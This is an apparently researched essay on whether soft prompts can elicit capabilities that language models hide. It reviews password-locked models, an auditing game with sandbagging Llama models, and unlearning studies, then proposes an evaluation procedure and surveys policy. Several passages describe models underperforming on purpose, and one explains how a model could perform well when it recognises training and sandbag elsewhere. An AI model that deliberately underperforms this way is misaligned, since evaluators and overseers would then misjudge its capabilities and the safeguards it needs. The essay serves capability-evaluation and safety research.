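They also tried written instructions that told the same model to check its intermediate results, which is mainly what the soft prompt made it do. The instructions closed at most 2.1% of the gap between the original's predictions and the expert's, compared with 86.8% for the soft prompt. This supports the premise that learned inputs elicit behaviour that hand-written prompts do not, although they tried only a few instructions and did not search thoroughly for better ones.

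Another of their experiments shows that a prompt can nearly match the expert it was trained to copy and still fall well short of what the frozen model can do. A small model scored 44.4% on difficult science questions, and 49.2% with a prompt trained to copy a science expert that scored 50.4%. Adding three prompts trained separately for mathematics, programming and following instructions raised the score to 57.8%.

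This method is hard to use for discovering unknown capabilities because it needs an expert that already shows the ability, and a developer with such an expert could test that expert directly. An evaluator without one would have to train the prompt on human solutions or reward the model for succeeding, and the prompt length needed to reach a given score could then be quite different. The 256 vectors also contain about a million numbers in a model of width 4,096, and the study did not test how much of the skill they supplied.

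## Elicitation tests on models with known hidden capabilities

If a soft prompt fails to raise an ordinary model's score, the model may lack the skill, or training may have missed a prompt that works. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows the best score the model could reach. Researchers avoid this problem by hiding a skill in a model themselves, so they know what the model can do and can measure how much of that skill an elicitation method recovers.

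### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024. They collected answers from a strong model and a much weaker one, and trained the strong model to give one kind or the other depending on the prompt. If *x* is a question, the training set is

{(*x*, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, strong answer)}.

For example, the training data might pair the question "What is 17 × 24?" with the weak model's wrong answer, 388. When the password appears before and after the question, the data would give the right answer, 408. After training on many such examples, the model performs about as badly as the weak model unless the prompt includes the password.

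The score with the password shows how much hidden performance a method could recover. Suppose a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it. A method that raises the score to 50% without the password has recovered (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 75% of the hidden performance.

Most of the locked models had seven billion weights and imitated a model with one billion. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what was wrong with code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects.

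### What fine-tuning recovered

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuning brought out a skill the model already had.

Eliciting the hidden capability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice answers are less informative and easier to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, while a page of code gives the model many chances to learn how a good answer differs from a bad one.

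The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from an older Llama model that made many mistakes, the locked models outperformed that model but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. This is a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a model may be better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

Demonstrations in one locked subject usually unlocked the other locked subjects, even when each had its own password, though results varied on MMLU. Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set had little effect. An evaluator who wants to avoid writing examples of a dangerous task therefore can't count on harmless examples to unlock the capability.

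Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning for cases where an evaluator can grade answers but not write good ones. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, a program picked the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those before trying again. This often recovered most of the hidden performance, but only if the locked model was right often enough to begin with. At a 10% success rate, 640 attempts produce about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training batch, but at 0.1% most rounds would produce one or none. The method did worst on maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at the task.

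Training a soft prompt with rewards would have the same difficulty, since the search needs some successes to learn from.

### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were locked, but testers in a real evaluation would not know whether a model had hidden capabilities. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, reproduced this uncertainty with a game between two teams.

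One team prepared five models, and auditors had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that underperformed unless the input contained a trigger. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed.

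| Model | What it was | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors' classification counted as correct if they assigned a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a harmless one at most 50%. They classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. The scoring rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but they were just as wrong in their written conclusion after the first phase, which said that Cedar was the only model fit to release.

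The auditors had relied mostly on prompting. They tried solved examples and sixteen instructions, including Bible verses and orders to do badly, and looked for surprising improvements. Many prompts, including irrelevant ones, raised harmless models' scores at least as much as the sandbagging models', although the auditors had expected irrelevant text not to help a harmless model. Comparing each model with a small one they knew to be harmless helped little, because different models responded to different prompts. The auditors rated Yew the most suspicious model, but it was a copy of that small model, padded with layers that did nothing.

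Fine-tuning worked much better, and one correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models. The auditors trained each model they tested on a single correct solution written by a stronger Claude model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, by close to the amount it had been underperforming. The auditors ran out of time to do the same for Oak on hacking tasks, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

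However, the choice of task for the demonstration mattered. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on others, but Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, barely improved at hacking after training on other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help with either of them, so a "helpful-only" model trained this way could still be sandbagging.

### Restoring an ability and detecting concealment

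The same fine-tuning also raised some harmless models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which helped convince the auditors that it was sandbagging. The small reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

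Part of these gains may also come from how the auditors chose the final model. They trained for many passes over the one demonstration and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation, which overstates the improvement.

If the aim is to restore ability, the reason a score went up matters little. The evaluator wants every model to perform as well as it can, and it does no harm if a model that was concealing nothing also improves. But if the aim is to detect concealment, the evaluator has to explain the increase. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have misunderstood the format, used a poor method or learned something from the demonstration.

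Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on the evaluation tasks to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This advice is sensible for measuring a dangerous capability, because the safeguards a model needs depend on what it can do. Detection would still be valuable, because a developer that knew its model was underperforming on purpose would have good reason to distrust the model's work on tasks that are hard to check.

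A higher score with a soft prompt is just as ambiguous. It can show that the first evaluation underestimated the model's capabilities, but not that the model was concealing them.

Even the score with a password is not always the right target. Oak gained only 13 points on the hacking tasks when the researchers supplied its trigger, and about 35 when they fine-tuned it on the demonstration. By the earlier formula, fine-tuning recovered more than 250% of the hidden performance. The demonstration may have shown Oak a better way to use its tools, so at least some of the gain probably did not come from hidden capability.

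### What a password guarantees

Locked models are especially useful for testing learned inputs because a password is itself an input. The password's embeddings already form a soft prompt that works. If the password has *m* tokens with embeddings *E*, and *L* is the loss with a given soft prompt, then the best soft prompt of *m* vectors satisfies

min *L*(*P*) ≤ *L*(*E*).

The conditional distance is therefore at most *m*, if the threshold is the loss that the password achieves.

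Whether a working soft prompt is guaranteed to exist depends on where the vectors go. Cedar's password came at the very start of the input, so some soft prompt in that position is certain to work. Greenblatt and colleagues put the password on both sides of the question, so an evaluator would need vectors on both sides to be sure. Oak's trigger was a difference in the layout of its tool descriptions, so vectors at the front might have the same effect but aren't guaranteed to.

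If the vectors are in the right place, a working soft prompt exists, so failure can only mean that the search didn't find one. It is not yet known whether optimisation can find one from demonstrations alone, without the password.

Guessing the password as text would be hopeless, because ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 amount to about 170 bits and a wrong guess may give no hint of the right one. But a soft prompt only has to switch the model from weak answers to strong ones, which it can do without matching the password. Petrov and colleagues similarly used one-vector prefixes to switch a small transformer between four skills.

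However, those four skills were not tied to a secret string. If a locked model responds only to inputs very close to its password, the gradient may be almost flat everywhere else, as in the earlier example of a skill with a sharp switch. The demonstrations could also mislead the search. Greenblatt and colleagues took many of theirs from GPT-4, and the soft prompt that best imitates GPT-4's wording may not be the one that gets the most answers right.

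Suppose again that a locked model scores 20% without its password and 60% with it. If a soft prompt raises the score to 58%, the search has probably succeeded. If the score reaches only 25%, the search has failed even though a solution existed. If it reaches 75%, the prompt has done something the password does not, perhaps by teaching the model part of the task.

A score of 58% could also come partly from the soft prompt teaching the model the skill. The evaluator could check this by training a soft prompt in the same way for the weak model that the locked one imitates. If the weak model improved just as much, the prompt would probably have taught the skill.

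Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that trained a soft prompt on a password-locked model. Hofstätter and colleagues built locked models whose coding ability was hard to elicit by prompting but not by fine-tuning, and the auditors in the game used ordinary prompts and fine-tuning. So no one appears to have run the most direct test of whether learned inputs can reveal a deliberately hidden skill, although it would need only existing methods and already released models.

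### Evidence from unlearned models

The closest evidence comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that learned input vectors could draw out knowledge that unlearning had supposedly deleted. However, the scores counted a question as answered if any of several attempts was right, and asking the unlearned model many times without the vectors also worked well, so the result doesn't show how much the vectors added.

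*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on 65 unlearned versions of a Llama model with eight billion weights. Text prompts found by automated search generally recovered little. Fine-tuning recovered far more, and did at least as well as the best text prompt on 64 of the 65 models. Trained input vectors tended to work better on the models where text prompts worked better. This suggests that learned inputs could help predict how a model will respond to untried text prompts, but it gives no reason to prefer them to fine-tuning for finding the most a model can do.

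A related method changes a frozen model's internal values instead of its input. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding fixed vectors in the middle and later layers recovered over half of the performance that unlearning had removed on English questions. The researchers calculated these vectors without the test questions, so the vectors are unlikely to have contained the answers. This is fairly good evidence that much of the knowledge was still in the weights, though an input alone might not recover it.

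Results from unlearned models are harder to interpret than those from locked models. Researchers know how well the model did before unlearning, but not how much of the knowledge is left. *Representational Inertia* (2026) finds that unlearned models keep some of it, and that the amount depends on the unlearning method. If a soft prompt fails on such a model, the knowledge may be gone.

Successful elicitation is also ambiguous, because the input may have supplied the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier experiment in which a trained text prefix raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on a biology test. The prefix had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. The test had just under 1,300 questions with four options each, so storing 55%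 of the answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, which would fit in the prefix.

This shows only that the answers would fit. The search had used fewer than ten questions, so it had no obvious source for the other answers. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, and used seven questions to find a prefix that worked on the copy. When they gave this prefix to the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Nobody had removed any knowledge from the original, so the prefix could not have been restoring it. The prefix may have carried information from the copy, as the researchers conclude, or it may have helped the original use knowledge it already had.

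Fine-tuning has a similar problem. Feng and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions about fictional authors whom researchers had invented after the model's release, so it could not have read about them. Its accuracy also improved on questions left out of the training. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns in the questions, which the model could use without knowing the facts.

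The answer format also affects the score. With a trained prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on the biology test when Feng and colleagues checked which answer letter it assigned the highest probability, but 26.3% when it had to write out an answer. An evaluator who used only the first measure might conclude that the prefix had restored knowledge that the model still couldn't give in a written answer.

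### Why locked models may be easy cases

Hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from a model that sandbags to serve a goal. A locked model hides its capabilities according to a simple rule about whether the input starts with a fixed password. If a model sandbagged to serve a goal, its concealment might instead depend on the whole situation, including whether it seems to be in a test.

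The hidden skill is also unusually prominent in a locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they trained their models to give the strong answers, which may have made those answers easier to recover than a skill the model seldom uses. Recovering the skill took two to four times as many demonstrations in small transformers that learned the weak and strong behaviour from the start as in those that learned it through later fine-tuning. Even then, it took few demonstrations, but these models had only 18 million weights and worked on a toy task.

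A model with its own reasons to underperform might also resist elicitation. Taylor and colleagues describe how it could perform well when it recognised training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could fail so consistently that there were no successes to reward. Training a soft prompt on demonstrations avoids the second problem because the model doesn't have to produce good answers first. But the prompt doesn't change the weights, so any tendency to sandbag would remain after the prompt was removed.

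Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are poorly suited to testing prompting methods, because they made no special effort to prevent prompts from unlocking the models. If a soft prompt recovered the hidden skill in one of these models, the lock might just have been weak. It would be more informative if a carefully trained soft prompt failed, since that would show that the search can miss a working input even in an easy case.

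*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a test model that resists both prompting and some further training. The paper cites work by Ryd and colleagues that recovered almost all of the hidden performance of ordinary locked models through training supervised only by a weaker model. A soft prompt that recovered the new model's hidden capabilities would therefore be much better evidence for learned inputs than success on an ordinary locked model.

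## Using learned inputs in a dangerous-capability evaluation

The last premise in the argument for learned inputs is that using them alongside fine-tuning gives a better risk estimate than fine-tuning alone. Anyone who can train a soft prompt for a model can usually fine-tune the model too, so an evaluator needs a reason to do both. Safety evaluators have hardly used soft prompts, but researchers have begun using them to make ordinary benchmarks fairer.

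### Separating knowledge from answer format

Benchmarks often mark a right answer wrong because it is in the wrong form. This mostly affects base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. In Erkan's example, a base model correctly works out that a child has 16 seashells. To be marked correct, it has to write "#### 16" and stop, but it keeps writing, repeats the question and answers 8.

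Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, correct for this with a soft prompt of ten vectors trained on the benchmark's own training questions. They tested seven models on seven datasets. Training took 80 updates and about 640 examples, or about a minute and a half of computing for a model with seven billion weights.

The experiment scored knowledge and format-following separately. On multiple-choice questions, a model was counted as knowing the answer if it gave the right option the highest probability. On open questions, a second model checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response. With ordinary prompts, even those with three solved examples, the base models' benchmark scores were close to zero on most datasets. With learned inputs, format-following rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge scores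 stayed about the same.

The models already had the knowledge, so this is a clear case of under-elicitation that a learned input corrected. But a soft prompt can raise a score enormously by fixing the format alone, so a safety evaluator who sees a large gain should check whether the content of the model's answers improved or only their format.

Ten vectors probably have enough capacity to learn new knowledge, although Erkan argues that they have only enough to learn a format. By Kuratov and colleagues' estimate, ten vectors in a Llama model with eight billion weights could carry about 49,000 bits, and the answers to 640 four-option questions take up only 1,280. The vectors more likely failed to learn new knowledge because training was so short that it used each example about once. *Soft Prompt Tuning for Augmenting Dense Retrieval with Large Language Models* (2023), which trained soft prompts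 to help models write search queries, concluded that the prompts learned specialist knowledge from their training data. An evaluator who copies the Aleph Alpha method should therefore also copy its separate measure of knowledge.

The soft-prompted scores of base models also predicted how the models would rank after full instruction training more reliably than scores from ordinary prompts did. This could help a developer leave a margin for later improvements, since a few minutes of soft-prompt training may give an early indication of what much longer training will bring out.

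### Running the evaluation

A full evaluation with learned inputs could go as follows.

1. Choose a harmless stand-in for the dangerous skill, with answers that software can grade. For hacking, the task might be to find a planted fault in a short program written for the test.
2. Divide the questions into a training set, a set for choosing between prompts, and a final test set that stays closed until the end. Variants of the same program should go into the same set, or the model may see near-copies of the test questions during training.
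3. Score the model with its default prompt, then look for the best text prompt. This search should get about as much effort as the soft prompt, and should include putting solved training examples into the context.
4. Train soft prompts of several lengths, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64 vectors, from five random starting points each.
5. Run the controls described earlier, such as random weights, scrambled labels and kinds of problem left out of training.
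6. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples, trying as many settings as for the soft prompts.
7. Open the test set and report every method's score, with the soft prompt's score at each length.

A stand-in task lets outsiders publish and repeat the work, but it cannot show that a model lacks the dangerous skill. In the auditing game, the model that hid its hacking ability barely improved at hacking after training on other tasks. The developer would still have to repeat the procedure on the real task under tight security.

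The closed test set matters because four lengths and five starting points produce 20 soft prompts, and the highest of their 20 scores will be partly due to luck. If a prompt's true score is 50%, its measured score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If all 20 prompts had that true score and their errors were independent, the highest measured score would be about 6.6 points too high on average.

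The evaluator also needs to know whether a difference between two methods could be due to chance. When Taylor and colleagues built their sandbagging models, they required the password to raise a score by at least ten points and the increase to pass McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which two set-ups disagree. Suppose that on 100 questions, only the soft prompt succeeds on 18 and only the text prompt succeeds on 6. The difference is 12 points, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If the numbers were 30 and 18, the difference would still be 12 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

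Another useful control is to repeat the same training on versions of the model saved earlier in its original training, as *How2Everything* (2026) did with Olmo 3, a seven-billion-weight model. If the extra training mainly taught a format, early versions should gain about as much as the finished model. Gains from imitating example answers were similar throughout, at 3.4 to 5.4 points. Gains from reinforcement learning rose from 3.6 points for a version 10% of the way through training to 20.3 for the finished one, so most of that improvement depended on something the model had learned in its original training. A developer could train the same soft prompt for several saved versions and check whether the gains rise in a similar way. Because even the early versions can read, this would be more informative than testing a random network.

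### Reading the results

Suppose the evaluator's test has 400 programs of ten lines each, and the model has to name the faulty line in each one. Guessing would score about 10%. The table shows three possible patterns of results, using invented numbers.

| Pattern | Default prompt | Best text prompt | Soft prompt | Fine-tuning | Untrained network with a soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text works too | 22% | 49% | 52% | 54% | 11% |
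| Only training works | 22% | 27% | 52% | 55% | 12% |
| Only fine-tuning works | 22% | 26% | 27% | 58% | 11% |

If a text prompt also raises the score, the default prompt understated the model's capability by at least 27 points, and anyone can get the missing performance by typing a better prompt. The soft prompt then adds almost nothing to the risk estimate. It does give some reassurance that the text search didn't miss much, because a different kind of search reached nearly the same score.

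When only training works, the evaluator must find out whether the examples taught the skill. If the soft prompt also works on kinds of fault that weren't in the training examples, and early versions of the model gain much less from it, the model probably had most of the skill already. That leaves the text prompt's weak result unexplained, so the evaluator should keep looking for wording that works. Until they find it, 27% is a provisional estimate for people who can only send text, and 55% is the better estimate for anyone who has the weights.

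The untrained network's low score matters here. If it had scored 48%, the soft prompt's 52% would say very little about hacking.

The results are hardest to interpret when only fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to find faults. The model may also have had the skill in a form that no prefix can bring out, or the soft-prompt search may have missed a prompt that works. Evaluators can investigate by fine-tuning again on a single demonstration, which was enough to restore the hidden skills in the auditing game. The skill was probably already there if one example takes the score most of the way to 58%, but the model was probably learning it if the score climbs slowly over hundreds of examples. This distinction matters little to a developer about to publish the weights, because an attacker with similar data could reach 58% either way.

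As with any evaluation, the highest score measured is only a lower bound on the model's best possible score. A soft prompt raises this bound if it beats the other methods and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If fine-tuning had also failed in the last pattern, the evaluator would know that the model can score about 27%, but its best possible score could still be far higher.

A failed search can still make a hidden skill less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the search finds skills that exist. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has a hidden skill. If the search finds such skills 80% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to

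(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If the search finds hidden skills only 20% of the time, a failed search lowers the chance that the model has one only to 44%. Both figures assume that the search never appears to find a skill that isn't there. Evaluators could estimate the success rate by running the same search on password-locked models, but the estimate would probably be too high because hidden skills may be easier to find in those models. Nobody appears to have measured the success rate for soft prompts, so evaluators don't yet have a good reason to treat a failed search as strong evidence that a skill is absent.

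### Choosing between soft prompts and fine-tuning

*GPT Understands, Too* (2021) compared text prompts, learned input vectors and fine-tuning on LAMA, a test of how many facts a model has picked up in training. A version of BERT with 109 million weights answered 31.1% of questions correctly with the test's original prompts, 43.3% with text prompts found by automated search, and 48.3% with learned vectors. On another version of the test, the model scored 52.3% with learned vectors and frozen weights, and 51.6% after fine-tuning.

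*Learning How to Ask* (2021) got a similar result on facts from one of the same collections. BERT was right less than 1% of the time with soft prompts that started as random vectors, and training the prompts raised this to 48.1%. But on a different collection of facts, a larger BERT improved only from 10.6% with earlier text prompts to 11.2% with soft prompts.

These results support the claim that learned inputs can outperform a serious search for text prompts and perform about as well as fine-tuning. However, a trained prompt can also learn which answers are common. If many of the people in a test were born in London, a prompt that makes the model more likely to answer "London" will gain some points without using any knowledge of those people. The models are also very small by current standards, and recalling a fact takes only one step.

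On harder problems, fine-tuning usually achieves more than learned inputs, as it did with Petrov and colleagues' small transformers. However, Zhang and colleagues' soft prompts nearly matched expert models trained with reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* found that training models on other models' answers to everyday questions often lowered their scores on standard tests. The paper tentatively attributes the drop to the model copying an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. A small amount of training on unrelated data to restore the old style recovered most of the loss. Evaluators often take demonstrations from a stronger model, as Taylor and colleagues did, so a fine-tuned score may understate what the model can do. A soft prompt trained to imitate the same demonstrations could have the same fault. It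 would be sensible to run each method at least once on correct answers that the model wrote itself.

Neither soft-prompt training nor fine-tuning is clearly faster for a safety evaluator. Soft-prompt training takes a minute and a half, but a brief LoRA run on the same 640 examples might also take minutes and might correct the format just as well. Erkan instead compares soft-prompt training with full post-training, which takes weeks on a computing cluster. Soft prompts have a small practical advantage when there are many tasks to test, because one frozen copy of the model can serve them all.

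The strongest argument for soft prompts is that a skill they elicit is more likely to have been in the model already. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* objects to LoRA because it changes how the model works internally and may add capabilities that the original lacked. Nordby rejects prefix tuning for the same reason. But freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that the model already had the skill, as the Kalamang prefix showed, and a fine-tuning run on one demonstration can be just as easy to interpret. A soft prompt's length does give a graded measure of how much help the model needed, but so does the number of demonstrations in fine-tuning, which is easier to compare between models of different widths.

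Soft prompts are also closer to what a user without the weights can do. The embeddings of any text, including a password, are a possible soft prompt, so the best soft prompt of a given length sets a ceiling on what text of that length can achieve in the same position. Fine-tuning provides no such ceiling. In practice, training may not find the best soft prompt, and attackers can write text much longer than 64 tokens. The ceiling may also be far higher than text can reach, since translating soft prompts into words lost about two-thirds of their performance in Kongsomjit and colleagues' experiments. A soft-prompt score is therefore a rough guide to how much a text search might have missed.

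Tasks with many steps are difficult for both methods. When a question has a known answer, an evaluator can compute the loss from the probability the model gives that answer. In a cyberattack of 300 commands, many commands might be reasonable at each step, success becomes clear only at the end, and gradients cannot pass through the computer under attack. As with password-locked models, the evaluator can train on demonstrations or rewards instead, but good demonstrations may be scarce, and rewards work only if the model sometimes succeeds.

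Nordby's method from the route-finding task might help. It gives the soft prompt a measure of how good each training attempt was, but it still needs some good attempts in the data. Developers have much more experience training agents by changing their weights than by training soft prompts.

Fine-tuning is therefore better for estimating the most that someone with the weights could do, and a soft prompt seldom adds much to it. Soft prompts could be more useful for a hosted model that accepts only text. For such a model, the fine-tuned score may be much too high and the text score much too low, and a soft prompt can show whether at least some input raises the model's score from the lower one to the higher one. The fourth premise is plausible when limited to this case, but no published study has tested it on a dangerous capability or a close stand-in.

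### What current rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and lists fine-tuning and prompt engineering among its examples (text reproduced by Zacherl, 2025, on the website *Code of Practice*). Signatories also agree to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The Code does not mention soft prompts, but this second requirement could cover them for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train a soft prompt for it.

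The Code also says that evaluation teams should get adequate access to the model, including gradients where appropriate, and the version with the fewest safety measures. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators should get the same access and time, although a developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified.

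Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. They say evaluators usually can't design new methods or re-run failed tests in three weeks or less. A soft prompt also normally requires white-box access. Charnock and colleagues match that access to what the Code calls "more innovative" processes rather than to current best practice, so few outside evaluators are likely to have it.

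Developers' policies vary in detail. OpenAI plans further training only for models whose weights it intends to publish. Another policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, commits its developer to fine-tuning whenever preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It plans to publish risk reports on its models and aims to have independent experts review the reports. Since April, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. But someone who reviews a report without testing the model may be unable to tell whether a stronger search would have changed the scores.

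The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, has published its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It lists techniques including better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent software, and several copies of a model that criticise one another. The list omits fine-tuning and soft prompts, although the institute's researchers took part in the auditing game and recommended fine-tuning afterwards. The institute also asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid leaks between training and test data, and report negative results. These steps would apply equally well to learned inputs.

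Much less is public about testing in the United States. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported in August that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not released it. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders therefore cannot check how hard the government's testers try to bring out a model's capabilities, or how long they have.

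As of December 2026, no developer or government appears to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation that used learned inputs. Outside evaluators could ask a developer to run their training code on its own servers and return only the scores. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained soft prompts on a small model derived from a large one, then transferred them to the large one. A developer could similarly give evaluators the small model and accept the soft prompts they train on it for use on the large one. If a transferred prompt failed to elicit a capability, that would be especially weak evidence that the large model lacks it, because the transfer might have caused the failure.

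With only a week of access, evaluators would have to do most of the work beforehand. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game prepared and checked their methods before they received the models, and this preparation didn't count toward their time limit. Evaluators could likewise write the tasks, collect demonstrations and rehearse the procedure on an open model. Once they had access, they should begin with text prompts and fine-tuning, because those scores correspond to what real attackers can do. If the two scores were close, a soft prompt would add little. If fine-tuning scored much higher than prompting, it would be worth spending the remaining days training soft prompts to find out whether an input alone could make up the difference.
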